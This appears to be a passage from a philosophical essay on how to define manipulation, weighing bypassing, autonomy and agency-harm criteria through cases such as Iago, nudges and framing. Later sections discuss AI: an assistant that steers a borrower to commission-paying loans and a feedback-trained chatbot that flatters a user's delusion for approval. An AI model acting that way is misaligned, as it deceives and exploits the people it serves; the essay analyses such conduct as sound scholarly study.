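Another choice is how to understand the purpose of our rational capacities. On a narrow conception that Gorin considers, they exist to help us achieve our ends, given the beliefs and values we already have. Jacques's capacities then did not fail when he killed himself because he thought that a life without God was pointless. On a wider conception, they should also guide us towards whatever there is good reason to do, whether or not we recognise it. His suicide then looks like a failure, because he was perhaps wrong to think that life without God would be meaningless, or that suicide was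 the right response if it was.

Gorin argues that neither conception saves the claim that manipulation always subverts reason. Against the narrow one, he imagines a doctor who uses a framing effect to get a frantic patient to make the choice she would have made if she were calm, which helps her achieve her ends. Against the wider one, he offers the two months of sound advice, which left the target with the beliefs she would have held if ideally informed and rational. Both counterexamples work only if we agree that these people were manipulated. I would probably not call it manipulation if the doctor had calmed the patient down, but the framing is harder to dismiss because it leads her to the right choice while she is still frantic.

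Objective standards also have a political risk. The economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller describe many sales and marketing practices as manipulative. Sarah Skwire, whom the encyclopedia cites, suggests that they do so because consumers' choices seem to them too irrational to explain any other way. She sees in this "contempt for the decisions made by people who are poorer" than they are. Whether or not she is being fair, anyone who infers manipulation from bad choices needs to be sure that the choices are bad, and the person choosing may know more about that.

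A reasonable compromise is to ask how well people respond to the facts in light of their *own* goals. Bianca does not want to kill innocent people, so the facts gave her a decisive reason to leave Clint alone. This fits Renzo's focus on manipulators who interfere with their target's view of what she has reason to do, given her values and circumstances. The compromise does not cover manipulators who change the values themselves. Renzo mentions child soldiers whose recruiters have brainwashed them into thinking that members of a minority have no moral worth. Such a child may pursue his new goals very competently. The compromise also does not distinguish *Bomb* from *Bomb III*.

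### The borrower and the assistant

Even when we know which reasons matter, we still have to say what "worse" is compared with. Suppose a woman often has to choose between two loans and clearly wants the one that will cost her less. On her own, she picks the better loan 60% of the time. With an AI assistant's help, she picks it 85% of the time. The best possible assistant would get her to 90%. Six months later, she chooses on her own again and picks the better loan only 50% of the time, no better than chance. These figures are invented but plausible.

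If any worsening counts as harm to her agency, the verdict depends entirely on which figures we compare:

| Comparison | Figures | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the assistant, against alone at the start | 85% and 60% | 25 points better | Not manipulation |
| With the assistant, against the best possible assistant | 85% and 90% | 5 points worse | Manipulation |
| Alone after six months, against alone at the start | 50% and 60% | 10 points worse | Manipulation |

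The most natural baseline is what the target would have done without the influence. The political theorist Robert Goodin uses a version of it when he says that manipulation goes against the target's "putative will", which Noggle explains as the decision she would have made had she not been manipulated. Goodin compares what people choose rather than how well they choose it, but he too compares them with an uninfluenced person. By this standard the assistant is plainly a good thing while she is using it.

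However, this baseline is too lenient on some advisers. Suppose the assistant could have raised her success rate to 90%, but it sometimes recommends a loan that pays its owner a commission, so she makes five fewer good choices in every hundred. She is still much better off than she would be alone, yet most of us would say the assistant, or at least somebody, was manipulating her on those five occasions. If the shortfall came from gaps in the assistant's data instead, nobody would call it manipulation. Her success rate is 85% in both cases, so no baseline can distinguish them.

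We could instead compare her with an ideally rational borrower, who would presumably pick the right loan every time if she had the relevant facts. NUS Law's *Manipulation and Practical Agency*, an announcement of a talk by Renzo, reports that he starts from an account of how well-functioning autonomous agents should "ideally exercise their practical agency" and then describes manipulation as a distinctive kind of interference with this process. That ideal may be fine for describing what manipulators interfere with, but it would not work as a baseline for a pure outcome criterion, since even the best possible assistant leaves her ten points short of perfection.

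Dowding and Oprea object that many philosophical accounts of manipulation don't account for how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. The objection has some force here, because the borrower was choosing badly before anyone tried to influence her. A criterion that leaves this out will lead us to blame the assistant for mistakes she would have made anyway.

Another problem is that the 85% figure measures how often she ends up with the better loan, not how well she responds to reasons. She might read the assistant's explanations and understand why one loan is cheaper, or she might just click on whatever it recommends. To find out, we could have the assistant occasionally recommend the worse loan and see whether she notices. If she never does, then her improvement is due to the assistant rather than her own reasoning, and it will last only as long as the assistant is available and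 right. We might accept that for loans and still be reluctant to say that her rational agency has improved.

### Short-term and overall autonomy

The fall from 60% to 50% looks like more lasting damage, perhaps because she is out of practice, but it compares her only with her own past, not with how she would have done without the assistant. The loans on offer may have become harder to compare, and without the assistant she might have fallen to 45%. In that case the assistant would have left her five percentage points better off, even though she does worse than before.

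If the assistant did cause the fall, we must still decide how to weigh it against the earlier gain. Her chance of choosing well is 25 points higher than it was originally when she uses the assistant, and 10 points lower when she later chooses alone. If every choice matters equally and her skill stays at 50%, ten assisted choices bring her 2.5 extra good decisions on average, and 25 later unassisted choices cancel them out. The assistant's overall effect on her decisions therefore depends on how many loans she later takes out without its help. That effect is useful to know, but it seems strange to make the definition of manipulation depend on it.

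Philosophers have faced the same problem in discussing whether manipulation is wrong because it undermines autonomy. In one case, Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving's manipulative tactic seems to support her autonomy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds the case of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers for her and improves her critical self-reflection.

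A defender of the autonomy account can say that both targets lose some autonomy in the short term but gain more overall. This explains why Irving might be justified even though another way of helping Tonya would have been better. Some will reply that we should not undermine a person's autonomy at all, even to give her more of it later. But distinguishing short-term from overall autonomy at least lets us say both that something was wrong with the tactic and that it was worth using.

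The distinction creates more trouble as part of a definition. Suppose the teacher gets the student to sign up by telling her, falsely, that all her friends have. If only the overall effect counts, and the class goes well, he has not manipulated her. If the class is so badly taught that she learns nothing, perhaps he has. But surely we don't have to wait until the end of term to tell whether he manipulated her. Using the *expected* effect avoids the wait, but still implies that he can't manipulate her into a class that is likely to make her more autonomous.

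The short-term version gives the expected verdict on the teacher. It also lets us say that Irving manipulated Tonya, if his tactic made her reason worse that evening. But someone tempted to return to an abuser may already be reasoning badly, and making her feel guilty about what her sister would think might bring her closer to her own considered judgement. If so, the tactic is not manipulation on either the short-term or the overall version, even though it is manipulative as the case is described.

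Renzo has a reply to cases like this, but it does not depend on Tonya's agency getting worse. He says that when I manipulate you into achieving one of your own goals, I am still not treating you as free to decide whether and how to pursue it. I have made your success my end and imposed that end on you. Tonya might reasonably resent this if she found out, but it would be just as true if Irving's tactic had left her thinking more clearly than before.

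The period matters in the other direction too. If Irving makes Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she will rely on his advice, the advice may be excellent at first. The harm comes later, when she cannot tell good advice from bad and no longer trusts herself to try. A criterion based only on her immediate decision might miss this harm. That would be a problem for the criterion, since gaslighting is perhaps the clearest example of manipulation that damages someone's rational agency.

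### Does manipulation leave autonomy intact?

So far we have assumed that manipulation usually harms rational agency, at least for a while. Sarah Buss denies something close to this. In a 2005 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, she argues that any obligation we have not to manipulate or deceive each other "has relatively little to do with the value of autonomy".

Her argument has two parts. The first is that manipulation does not take away the target's ability to choose. Manipulators usually count on their targets to make a choice, as Al counts on Bianca. Bianca would have decided differently if she had understood the situation, but that does not show that her decision was not really her own. As Renzo says in setting out Buss's point, the same can be said of anyone who makes an ordinary mistake. Bianca would have decided differently in *Bomb II* too if she had known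 about the lighting, and nobody thinks that the optical illusion took away her autonomy.

Buss also denies that autonomous people would rationally refuse to be manipulated. She thinks manipulation and deception are everywhere in human life and often harmless or even valuable. Her most notable example is romantic love. Cultivating it often involves, and may even require, a good deal of behaviour that we could fairly call manipulation.

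Gorin supports this conclusion by looking at theories of autonomy. On one influential theory, people act autonomously when they act on desires that they want to act on. Subliminal messages might, in principle, give a woman the desire to slap her friend and the desire to be the kind of person who wants to. If she then slaps her friend, she acts autonomously by this theory, even though somebody has obviously manipulated her.

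Other theories concern how people came to have their desires. John Christman asks, roughly, whether a person would have resisted the development of a desire if she had paid attention to that process, and requires that nothing inhibited her self-reflection. Gorin objects that her resistance depends on her other attitudes, which a manipulator may also have shaped. Some methods also don't inhibit self-reflection. A cafeteria manager who knows that people tend to take what they see first may put the most profitable dishes at the front of the line. Gorin thinks the manager manipulates at least some of his customers without undermining anyone's autonomy. That example is less convincing than the slap, because it is easy to doubt that the customers have been manipulated, or to say that they have lost a very small amount of autonomy.

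One reply to Buss is to adopt a more demanding conception of autonomy. People who have false beliefs or are under pressure can still choose, but they may be less able to achieve the ends they have autonomously chosen. Bianca, for example, wants to save innocent lives but kills an innocent man, and it doesn't seem unreasonable to call this a loss of autonomy. In a passage Gorin quotes, Buss says that manipulation can prevent people from governing themselves "with an accurate understanding" of their situation. The disagreement may therefore be partly about whether to use the word "autonomy" for what manipulated people lose.

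The agency-harm criterion can likewise survive the first part of Buss's argument, because it requires only that targets respond less well to reasons, not that they lose the ability to choose. But her comparison with natural mistakes is still a problem for the pure outcome version. If Al's deception and the odd lighting impair Bianca's agency equally, the impairment cannot be what distinguishes manipulation from other ways of being misled.

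Renzo concedes that manipulation undermines our capacity for autonomous agency no more than mistakes that nobody intended, and that Bianca is equally responsible for what she does in all three cases. But he thinks it matters whether Al tricked her, because this affects whether she is *liable* to defensive harm. Roughly, she is liable if someone could harm her to protect Clint without wronging her. Renzo argues that in *Bomb* Al's liability pre-empts hers to some degree, and that in some cases of manipulation only the manipulator is liable. We can therefore treat victims of manipulation differently from people who have made honest mistakes without supposing that their agency is more impaired.

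A defender of autonomy can answer the romantic examples differently, by denying that manipulation is wrongful when autonomous people would consent to it. This leaves the definition unchanged, since harmless manipulation is still manipulation. Whether courtship meets the agency-harm criterion is a separate question. People in love often weigh evidence poorly, but they may also notice reasons for kindness that they would otherwise have missed.

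Renzo's later work probably contains the best answer to Buss. He agrees that the target keeps her capacity to respond to reasons, but says the manipulator exploits it to serve his own ends. Her practical agency is, in his words, "coopted by the manipulator and turned against itself". This explains why Bianca might feel that Al had violated her but would not feel that way about the lighting. But this answer requires a manipulator who has ends and uses her to pursue them, so it is not available to anyone who dropped the intention clause to cover the "watch next" prompt.

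## Does ordinary helpful persuasion count as manipulation?

The bypassing criterion misses manipulators such as Jones, the candidate who wins votes by quoting Scripture he doubts. Critics also say it is too broad, because it counts many innocent people as manipulators. A friend's tone of voice, a doctor's reputation or a shocking photograph can change what people do before they have deliberated, and people usually don't object to this.

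### The argument

The complaint can be set out in four steps.

1. Influence is manipulative if it moves people in some way other than through their conscious weighing of reasons.
2. Trusted testimony, useful rules of thumb, vivid warnings, appeals to the Golden Rule and smart clothes at an interview all move people in some other way.
3. These influences are not manipulative, or at least not normally.
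4. So the claim in step 1 is false.

The argument is valid, so anyone who wants to keep the criterion has to reject or revise one of its premises. Its conclusion is fairly modest, because even if every step is right, bypassing might still be one of several ingredients of manipulation, and we would only need to find the others. But a defender of the criterion has to answer every proposed counterexample, since one good one is enough to refute it.

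Cohen calls the bypassing view "hugely overinclusive" and thinks there are endless counterexamples. You smile at a clerk to get better service. You laugh at a friend's joke to show that you are no longer angry. You let people see that you are in pain, and they treat you more gently. His most ambitious example is language itself. "Go on, do as you said!" can be an order, a plea or a sarcastic remark to someone who obviously can't do it. Listeners mostly rely on the speaker's tone and manner to tell which is meant, without assessing these as reasons. If this kind of influence bypasses reason, the bypassing view implies that all language is manipulation, which is absurd. Cohen allows that a good enough theory of how listeners interpret speakers might rescue the view. But then that theory would be what distinguishes innocent speech from manipulation, and bypassing alone would still not be sufficient.

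Overbreadth also creates a practical problem. In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) warns that if the criteria for manipulation are much too broad, designers who try to build non-manipulative AI systems will face overly stringent requirements. A health app, for example, would be much less useful if it could not encourage its users.

### The warning, the surgeon and the doctor

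The picture of diseased lungs on a cigarette packet gives smokers no new information, so if it changes their behaviour, it presumably does so by frightening or disgusting them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless expresses doubt that such pictures are manipulative. One reason to agree is that a smoker may know that smoking causes lung cancer but give the danger less weight than he would if he thought about it properly. The picture may bring him closer to giving it that weight.

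This defence works only if the fear roughly matches the risk. Suppose the packet showed a hideous skin disease that smoking causes in one smoker in ten million. Everything on the packet might be true, but the picture would be much harder to call innocent. *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, a 2012 workshop draft by Barnhill, describes a member of Congress who gives a speech about a spending bill. The speech is full of acronyms and programmes that most citizens have never heard of. The politician then holds up a chart with a single red line pointing down and announces that the economy will tank if the bill passes. Barnhill counts this vivid warning as manipulation. Critics can accept that verdict, because their argument requires only that some vivid warnings are not manipulative.

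The surgeon who tells her patient that 90% of people survive an operation is a less useful example for critics of the criterion, because people disagree about whether she manipulates him. Gorin says that she does. A critic who treats her influence as obviously innocent assumes something that a defender of the criterion has good reason to deny.

The trusted doctor is the clearest of these cases. Her patient has not weighed the evidence for the drug and probably couldn't, but nobody would call the doctor a manipulator merely because the patient trusts her. The doctor very likely relies on trials she did not run and whose data she has never seen, so if taking someone's word were enough to make a person a victim of manipulation, she would be one too.

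### Too strict or too loose

The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that a defender who tries to exclude these cases by defining "bypass" more carefully faces a dilemma. The strict reading, which requires that the target not deliberate at all, excludes the trusted doctor and the cigarette packet, but also Iago and the guilt-tripping mother. The loose reading, which counts any non-rational influence on deliberation, includes Iago and the mother, along with nearly everything on the critics' list.

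Moral persuasion, for instance, often involves getting people to imagine how they would feel if someone treated them as they are about to treat someone else. This use of the Golden Rule can appeal more to feelings than to facts. Smart clothes can also persuade, but according to the encyclopedia, how a person dresses on one occasion provides little or no rational basis for conclusions about what they are like day to day. One could reply that a suit at least shows that the candidate knows what the occasion requires, which is some evidence of what they are like, though probably not enough to justify the impression the suit makes.

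The strict reading is also too broad in some cases, which the dilemma does not mention. Klenk borrows Sunstein's example of a passenger who yells to warn a driver about an accident. If the driver brakes before he has had time to think, the shout has literally bypassed his deliberation. The strict reading therefore implies that the passenger manipulates the driver but Iago does not manipulate Othello, and both verdicts are clearly wrong. A defender could add that bypassing is harmless when the target would have done the same thing on reflection. But then a subliminal advertisement for Coke would not manipulate anyone who would have wanted one on reflection.

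Another way out is to widen "reason" to include emotion, and there are independent grounds for doing so. Some philosophers think that the sharp separation of reason from emotion is a mistake, and that the critics' argument depends on it. On this view, somebody who understands that a tumour may kill him and feels nothing has not understood it very well, and a warning that frightens him addresses his reason as much as a statistic does. Conscious weighing of reasons also looks like too idealised a standard for ordinary life. Cohen makes a similar point against Gorin, who counts influence as manipulative if it exploits means that do not reliably track reasons. A friendly pat on the shoulder to encourage a colleague does not track reasons, and only a very rigorous idea of self-governance would require it to.

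Widening the meaning of "reason" solves the problem of the cigarette packet, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, we still have to say which appeals to emotion are manipulative. Presumably the mother's appeal to her son's guilt is manipulative and an appeal to the Golden Rule isn't. Telling such appeals apart is close to what the idea of bypassing was supposed to do.

Barnhill's draft includes pairs of cases that make this question more tractable, since the method of influence is much the same within each pair.

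| Method | Manipulation, according to Barnhill | Not manipulation, according to Barnhill |
|---|---|---|
| Guilt | A father keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she takes a holiday in Brazil, and she cancels it | A father keeps telling his daughter, who has embezzled money, that it was wrong, and she returns it |
| Flirting | A nurse gets a stubborn patient to take his heart medicine by asking whether he is going to make her beg | Someone asks for a date in a cute, flirtatious way |
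| The smell of cookies | A homeowner bakes cookies before an open house so that buyers will be more inclined to make an offer | A baker puts fresh cookies in an open window so that passers-by will come in and buy some |

A plausible explanation is that the feeling is relevant to the decision in the innocent cases and barely relevant in the others. Guilt is an appropriate response to having embezzled money. You may learn something from flirting about what a date would be like, but not about whether to take heart medicine. The smell of cookies probably means a bakery sells good ones, but it doesn't show whether a house needs a new roof.

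If this is right, defenders of the widened view can say that an emotional appeal is manipulative when it produces a feeling that does not fit the situation. However, this replaces the bypassing criterion with a different one. The test is now whether the target ends up in what Noggle calls a faulty mental state, meaning a belief, desire, emotion or pattern of attention that falls short of the norm for it. The embezzler's guilt may have bypassed her conscious deliberation just as thoroughly as the holidaymaker's did.

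Judgements about fit can also be hard. In a passage that Cohen quotes, Noggle says that staging a house for sale and dressing well for an interview do not clearly deserve the label "manipulation". Yet Barnhill thinks that baking cookies before an open house, a clear example of staging, is manipulative.

### Trust and rules of thumb as reasoning

Defenders might instead deny that trust and rules of thumb bypass reason. The patient isn't weighing any evidence when she takes the drug, but her trust may still depend on reasons. If she learned that the manufacturer paid the doctor for each prescription, or that the doctor had lost her licence, she would probably stop trusting her. On this view, the patient's ability to respond to reasons for distrust is still working when she has no such reasons.

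Much the same may be true of heuristics, the mental shortcuts that people use to decide quickly. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has long argued that simple heuristics can serve people well in environments that suit them. Cohen defends the cafeteria customer who takes the salad because it is right in front of him. Creatures with limited attention have to concentrate on what stands out. It can also be rational to take the first acceptable dish rather than spend a short lunch break looking for something slightly tastier.

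In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* (2019), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that a well-designed nudge gives people a reason, and that the mental mechanism it acts on is there to respond to such reasons. Putting the salad at eye level, for example, might be an implicit recommendation, and people have some reason to follow a recommendation from a cafeteria that knows its food. Levy therefore rejects the assumption, shared by opponents of nudges and many supporters, that nudges bypass our reasoning. Opponents say that this bypassing threatens our autonomy, while supporters who accept the assumption regard the bypassing as inevitable.

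Levy's *Nudges in a post-truth world* makes a more limited claim about "nudges to reason", which make people more responsive to genuine evidence. He argues that at least some of these nudges appeal to mechanisms that partly make up our deliberative capacities. If so, it would be a mistake to say that they bypass those capacities.

A mechanism that normally responds to reasons can also respond to imitations of them. Cohen describes someone who wants to jump the queue for a photocopier and asks to go first "because I have to make some copies". This is no reason to go first, since everyone else in the queue presumably has to make copies too. But Cohen reports research in which it worked as well as saying that one was in a rush. The listener has a sensible habit of making way for people who have a reason, and the word "because" was enough to trigger it. Cohen thinks the request is manipulative,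 although it is truthful. He also mentions toothpaste makers who add an inert white pigment so that customers will associate the paste with clean white teeth. An impostor in a white coat can abuse a patient's trust in doctors in the same way.

Levy could say that these are not well-designed nudges, because no genuine reason lies behind the cue. That seems right, but the patient's mind may work in exactly the same way whether the person in the white coat is a doctor or an impostor. The two cases differ in whether she has good reason to trust the person, and we can say this without mentioning bypassing.

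Using this reply to defend the bypassing criterion also risks making the criterion too narrow. If trust and heuristics are forms of reasoning, then the impostor has not bypassed the patient's reasoning either. The more automatic responses we count as reasoning, the fewer influences bypass it. Eventually the criterion covers little besides subliminal advertisements, and its defenders are back to the strict reading.

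Even if heuristics are forms of reasoning, someone may trigger one in another person when it will serve that person badly. Parmer, in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, analyses a nudge as a feature of the environment that enables a disposition to decide with a particular heuristic. A person is nudged when the feature triggers that disposition. Parmer uses this analysis to clarify the worry that nudging undermines a person's ability to reason *well*. A customer who picks the first acceptable sandwich is reasoning well enough, but if a lender's website gets him to choose a mortgage in the same way, he probably isn't. This worry applies whether or not the heuristic is a form of reasoning, and it fits the agency-harm criterion more naturally.

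### How much deliberation is enough

Sunstein's 2016 test avoids some of these problems by counting influence as manipulative only to the extent that it does not engage deliberation *sufficiently*, so some non-rational influence is not manipulative. A smoker sees the packet many times a day and has plenty of chances to think about it. The patient can ask her doctor questions. An interviewer notices the suit, but she also reads the candidate's references and talks to him for an hour. In each case, the influence seems to leave enough room for deliberation.

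Cohen objects that prevailing norms determine what is sufficient, and that no definition can capture these norms. If you try to persuade your partner to give the relationship another chance, or a friend to drop what he is doing and join you on an adventure, you will probably use more than arguments. When this becomes manipulation depends on the relationship, the situation and the personalities involved. Someone who knows all this may be able to tell when you have gone too far, but the word "sufficiently" does not help them do so.

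This shows that the test is vague, but a vague test can still be useful. Courts decide whether people took reasonable care, even though what counts as reasonable also varies with the circumstances. A worse problem is that the prevailing norms may be bad. Suppose every hotel website falsely claims to have only one room left, and most customers have come to expect this. The claim then gives customers as much chance to deliberate as they are used to, but the websites are still trying to rush them with a lie.

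A defender could say that the standard is how much deliberation a decision deserves and the situation allows, regardless of what people are used to. This is more promising because it explains why the passenger may shout at the driver, who has no time to deliberate, and why a house purchase deserves more thought than the smell of cookies encourages. But to apply this standard, we must already know how people ought to make each kind of decision. Two people who disagree about whether a patient should hear both the survival rate and the death rate will also disagree about whether the surgeon has sufficiently engaged the patient's deliberation.

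### Accepting the breadth

All these replies try to narrow the criterion. One could also accept that interview clothes and comforting smiles are manipulative, but say that they are usually not wrong.

Cohen's own theory goes some way in this direction. In a later chapter of his book, Cohen (2025), in *Manipulation*, treats manipulation as a *cluster concept*. No single criterion is necessary for such a concept to apply, and an instance is more typical the more of the criteria it meets. He lists ten for manipulation:

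- the kind of intention behind the influence
- the intensity of that intention
- getting into the target's head
- exploiting a psychological vulnerability
- bypassing or subverting rational control
- a lack of transparency
- the effect on the target
- whether the influencer acts for their own sake
- whether the target is a pawn in the influencer's grand plan
- how little one would expect influence in the situation

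Iago scores highly on nearly all of these. The job candidate acts for his own sake and perhaps influences the interviewer's thinking a little, but everybody expects him to dress up and nobody is hiding anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia explains that the theory unites the list through the metaphor of operating a person like a mechanism, which Cohen calls "mechanification". The metaphor fits Iago very well and the candidate hardly at all, and the cases between them lie on a continuum with no clear boundary.

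The theory also explains an apparent inconsistency in Cohen's examples. His book opens with an ordinary morning on which you commit or undergo a series of manipulations. You choose clothes to impress potential collaborators, and you give your grouchy landlord a big smile because you need to stay on good terms with him. A few pages later, Cohen gives dressing for a job interview and smiling at a clerk as examples of behaviour that is not normally manipulative. This would be hard to defend if manipulation were an all-or-nothing concept, but if it is a cluster concept, Cohen can say that the smile for the landlord is more calculated and so lies further along the continuum, though surely not very far.

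In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation* (2026), Cohen argues that manipulation is often bad but not inherently so, because no relevant wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He adds that manipulation works as a "social lubricant", helping people cooperate and understand each other where rational persuasion would be ineffective or make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of using non-rational means to quiet someone's insecurities so that they can get on with other people. On this view, a host who makes the evening better by seating a shy guest next to a cheerful one and praising the shy guest's bad jokes is still manipulating him.

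The encyclopedia replies that people who call something manipulation usually mean to criticise it, so a neutral definition misses part of what they mean. Cohen could answer that we disapprove because we think mainly of extreme examples, just as people who mainly hear about shark attacks may think badly of sharks. That may well be true, but a neutral definition still leaves us without a word for the suspect kind of influence, which is what worries patients, customers and regulators.

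Cohen's theory is no defence of the bypassing criterion, because bypassing or subverting rational control is only one of the ten features on his list. Influence can have this feature and be innocent, or lack it and be manipulative. Anyone who wants to keep the criterion has to adopt Cohen's moral neutrality without his cluster theory, and say that all non-rational influence is manipulation but most of it is harmless. This gives up one of the criterion's main attractions, its explanation of why manipulation spoils consent. If a doctor's reassuring smile is manipulation, then either very few patients have ever validly consented to anything or manipulation does not, as such, spoil consent.

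The cluster theory has another drawback. Cohen says that perception determines which combinations of the criteria qualify as manipulation. If one person sees manipulation in the surgeon's framing and another doesn't, they can use the list to say what they disagree about, but not to settle who is right. Counterexamples to a theory of this kind are also hard to imagine. The philosopher Felicia Ackerman proposed an earlier version in 1995. Barnhill found it tempting, and joked that she would fall back on it once readers had raised seventeen counterexamples to her own definition.

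Barnhill has since suggested a more practical approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia quotes. She thinks that for many purposes we should identify the specific feature of an influence that prompts the charge of manipulation and ask whether influence of that sort is a problem. A hospital could then consider whether surgeons should be allowed to leave out the death rate, without first deciding whether leaving it out is manipulative. This is probably good advice for hospitals, though it doesn't address what manipulation is.

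### When some framing is unavoidable

Defenders of nudges have a separate argument that the surgeon isn't manipulative. She has to frame the risk somehow, they say, so choosing the frame deliberately isn't manipulation. The passenger in the crowded subway car is a counterexample to that inference. He couldn't avoid bumping people, but he still had no right to bump his rival out of the door.

The surgeon could fairly object that she is not much like this passenger. He could have avoided that particular push by standing still, but she has no neutral option, since saying that 10% die pushes her patient away from the operation. He also pushes his rival to harm him, while she wants her patient to get the treatment she thinks is best. These differences may well make her conduct easier to justify, but they don't show that it isn't manipulation. The argument also exaggerates how little choice she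 has. Some framing is unavoidable, but she can weaken it by giving both figures and checking that the patient's preference stays the same.

Suppose the surgeon instead tosses a coin before each consultation and says "90% survive" if it lands heads. Patients who hear these words are affected just as they would be if she had chosen the words to get their agreement. If we think she manipulates patients only when she chooses the words, the difference lies in her rather than in the patients. But if the bypassing criterion is understood purely in terms of what happens in the target, it must apply equally to both cases. The fact that framing is unavoidable therefore doesn't clear the surgeon who chooses her words, but it does count against the criterion, which would make the coin-tossing surgeon a manipulator too.

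Levy attributes another version of the argument to supporters of nudging, who say that if we do not nudge ourselves in our own interests, the same processes will tend to work to our detriment. For example, a cafeteria that doesn't promote salad may end up with cake at eye level instead. This is a reasonable case that nudging people towards salad is justified, but it doesn't show that the nudge isn't manipulative, since manipulative acts can be justified too.

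### Influence that improves deliberation

The agency-harm criterion fares better against the objection from ordinary persuasion. It does not require anyone to weigh reasons consciously, and a good warning makes people better at responding to reasons. Noggle, whom Cohen quotes, says that sincere non-rational persuasion tries to improve a person's decision-making, for example by giving her a better emotional appreciation of the relevant facts. One of his examples, which Barnhill cites, is reminding someone of starving children in Rwanda and vividly describing their plight. Cohen's simplest case is highlighting the main ideas in a text, which influences a reader through presentation rather than content but helps her think by letting her concentrate on those ideas.

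Appealing to the Golden Rule passes the test too, at least when it gets people to notice suffering they had overlooked. So does shouting to the driver, who responds to a good reason for braking that he hadn't seen. The trusted doctor's patient is no worse at responding to reasons than she would have been on her own, though she may be worse at it than if the doctor had explained the evidence. Whether the picture on the cigarette packet is manipulative depends on how smokers react to it. It isn't if it makes them take a real risk more seriously. But if it disgusts them so much that they buy a case to cover the packet and avoid thinking about the subject, it may have made them worse at responding to reasons, and the criterion would count a well-meant warning as manipulation.

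Some innocent influence still counts as manipulation under this test. Cohen imagines a couple on a bad date who discuss abstract ideas to avoid an embarrassing silence. They argue carelessly, and each goes home with a couple of new beliefs based on bad arguments. They are slightly worse off as thinkers, but neither has manipulated the other. Cohen also quotes the medieval philosopher Maimonides, who says that teachers must sometimes give students a somewhat inaccurate idea of a difficult matter so that they can learn an easier one first. A defender of the test could say that the students' understanding improves in the end, but the couple's probably doesn't.

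The criterion also excludes some cases that Cohen considers manipulative. In one of them, Michael gives Rachel excellent advice to stop looking for a job and take a master's degree. He plans to do the same, but he knows that Rachel compulsively does the opposite of whatever he does, so he keeps a straight face and speaks without enthusiasm to stop her from guessing his plans. This prevents her from irrationally rejecting good advice, so she responds to reasons better than she would have otherwise. Cohen still thinks that Michael is acting manipulatively. One could reply that Michael is only being tactful, but he is managing her psychology without her knowledge, and tactful people often do that too.

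Interview clothes are perhaps the hardest case for the agency-harm criterion, because a suit can make an interviewer think better of a candidate than the evidence warrants. If any loss of accuracy counts as manipulation, the candidate manipulates her. A defender of the criterion could exclude small effects, or accept that he manipulates her very slightly. But an experienced interviewer knows that almost everyone dresses up and probably allows for it. If so, the suit hardly affects her judgement, and a good candidate who dressed badly might mislead her more.

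## Does every influential technology count as manipulative?

People rarely check a calculator's arithmetic. If influence is manipulative whenever it changes a belief without conscious deliberation, then calculators routinely manipulate their users. Critics can add that technology seldom influences people through argument, so a definition based only on effects seems to make every influential technology manipulative. Definitions written for AI systems are a good test of this charge because some of them omit the manipulator's intentions.

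### A definition without intent

The most detailed of these comes from Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*. They worked at the AI company DeepMind and were concerned with systems that act only by producing text, and with what such systems might learn to do if their designers accidentally rewarded the wrong thing. They start from tactics much like those that Irving tries on Tonya, including flattery, guilt trips and threats to stop talking to someone who doesn't comply. No single theory of manipulation seemed to them to cover all of these, so they combined three. Under their definition, a system's communication is manipulative if

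1. a person registers something from the system,
2. the person responds in a way that benefits the system, and
3. the response results from bypassed deliberation, from a faulty mental state that the person has adopted, or from pressure, meaning that the person faces a cost from the system for not doing what it says.

The second condition uses "benefit" in a technical sense, since it is not obvious that anything can benefit a chatbot in the ordinary sense. Designers train a system with an objective function, a formula that scores its performance, and Kenton and colleagues count a response as benefiting the system if it improves the score. The condition is meant to separate manipulation that the objective encourages from mere error. Designers can usually look up a machine's objective, whereas what counts as a benefit to a human manipulator is often unclear.

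The third condition combines theories that philosophers usually treat as rivals. Bypassed deliberation covers subliminal advertising, faulty mental states cover Iago's manipulation of Othello, and pressure covers a teenager nagging for a phone. The definition therefore includes most of the cases that the bypassing criterion wrongly excludes. But any one of the three causes is enough to meet the condition, so if one is too broad, the whole definition is too broad.

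None of the definition's conditions mentions intent. Kenton and colleagues think it is difficult to ascribe intentions to existing AI systems and may remain so. They cite the philosopher Marcia Baron, who argues that even human manipulators need not be aware of an intent to manipulate. However, Baron does require manipulators to intend that the other person do something, which the definition does not.

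### A chatbot that learns from approval

Companies train many chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate the chatbot's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they rate highly more likely. Imagine a chatbot that learns this way from its own users, who can press a thumbs-up button.

One user asks when the Suez Canal opened. The chatbot correctly answers 1869, and she believes it without checking and presses the button. Another user is convinced that the canal's shipping timetables contain coded messages for him. The chatbot tells him that he has noticed something the experts missed. He is delighted and presses the button too.

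Both users have registered a message and responded in a way that raises the chatbot's score. The second user's response also results from a faulty mental state, because the flattery has strengthened a false belief. The first user has no faulty mental state and is under no pressure, but she accepted the date without weighing any evidence for it. If taking someone's word bypasses deliberation, as critics of the bypassing criterion assume, then her response also has one of the three causes, and both replies count as manipulative under the definition.

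The condition about benefit does not separate the two users. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, explain the relevant kind of incentive with causal influence diagrams, which use arrows to show how a system's actions affect its surroundings and its reward. A system has an incentive to influence something if a path from its actions to its reward runs through that thing. For our chatbot, one arrow runs from the reply to the user's belief, and another from that belief to the thumbs-up. The diagram is the same for both users. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system with an incentive will not necessarily act on it.

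A defender of Kenton and colleagues could exclude the first user by reading "bypassed" strictly, so that it covers only responses made without any deliberation. When bypassing was the only criterion, this reading failed to count Iago and the guilt-tripping mother as manipulators. The combined definition would still count them, because its other two causes cover their cases. Kenton and colleagues do not take advantage of this, which is a little surprising. They note that it is unclear what counts as bypassing deliberation, but they accept that their definition covers graphic images of the dangers of smoking, which suggests that they have a looser reading in mind.

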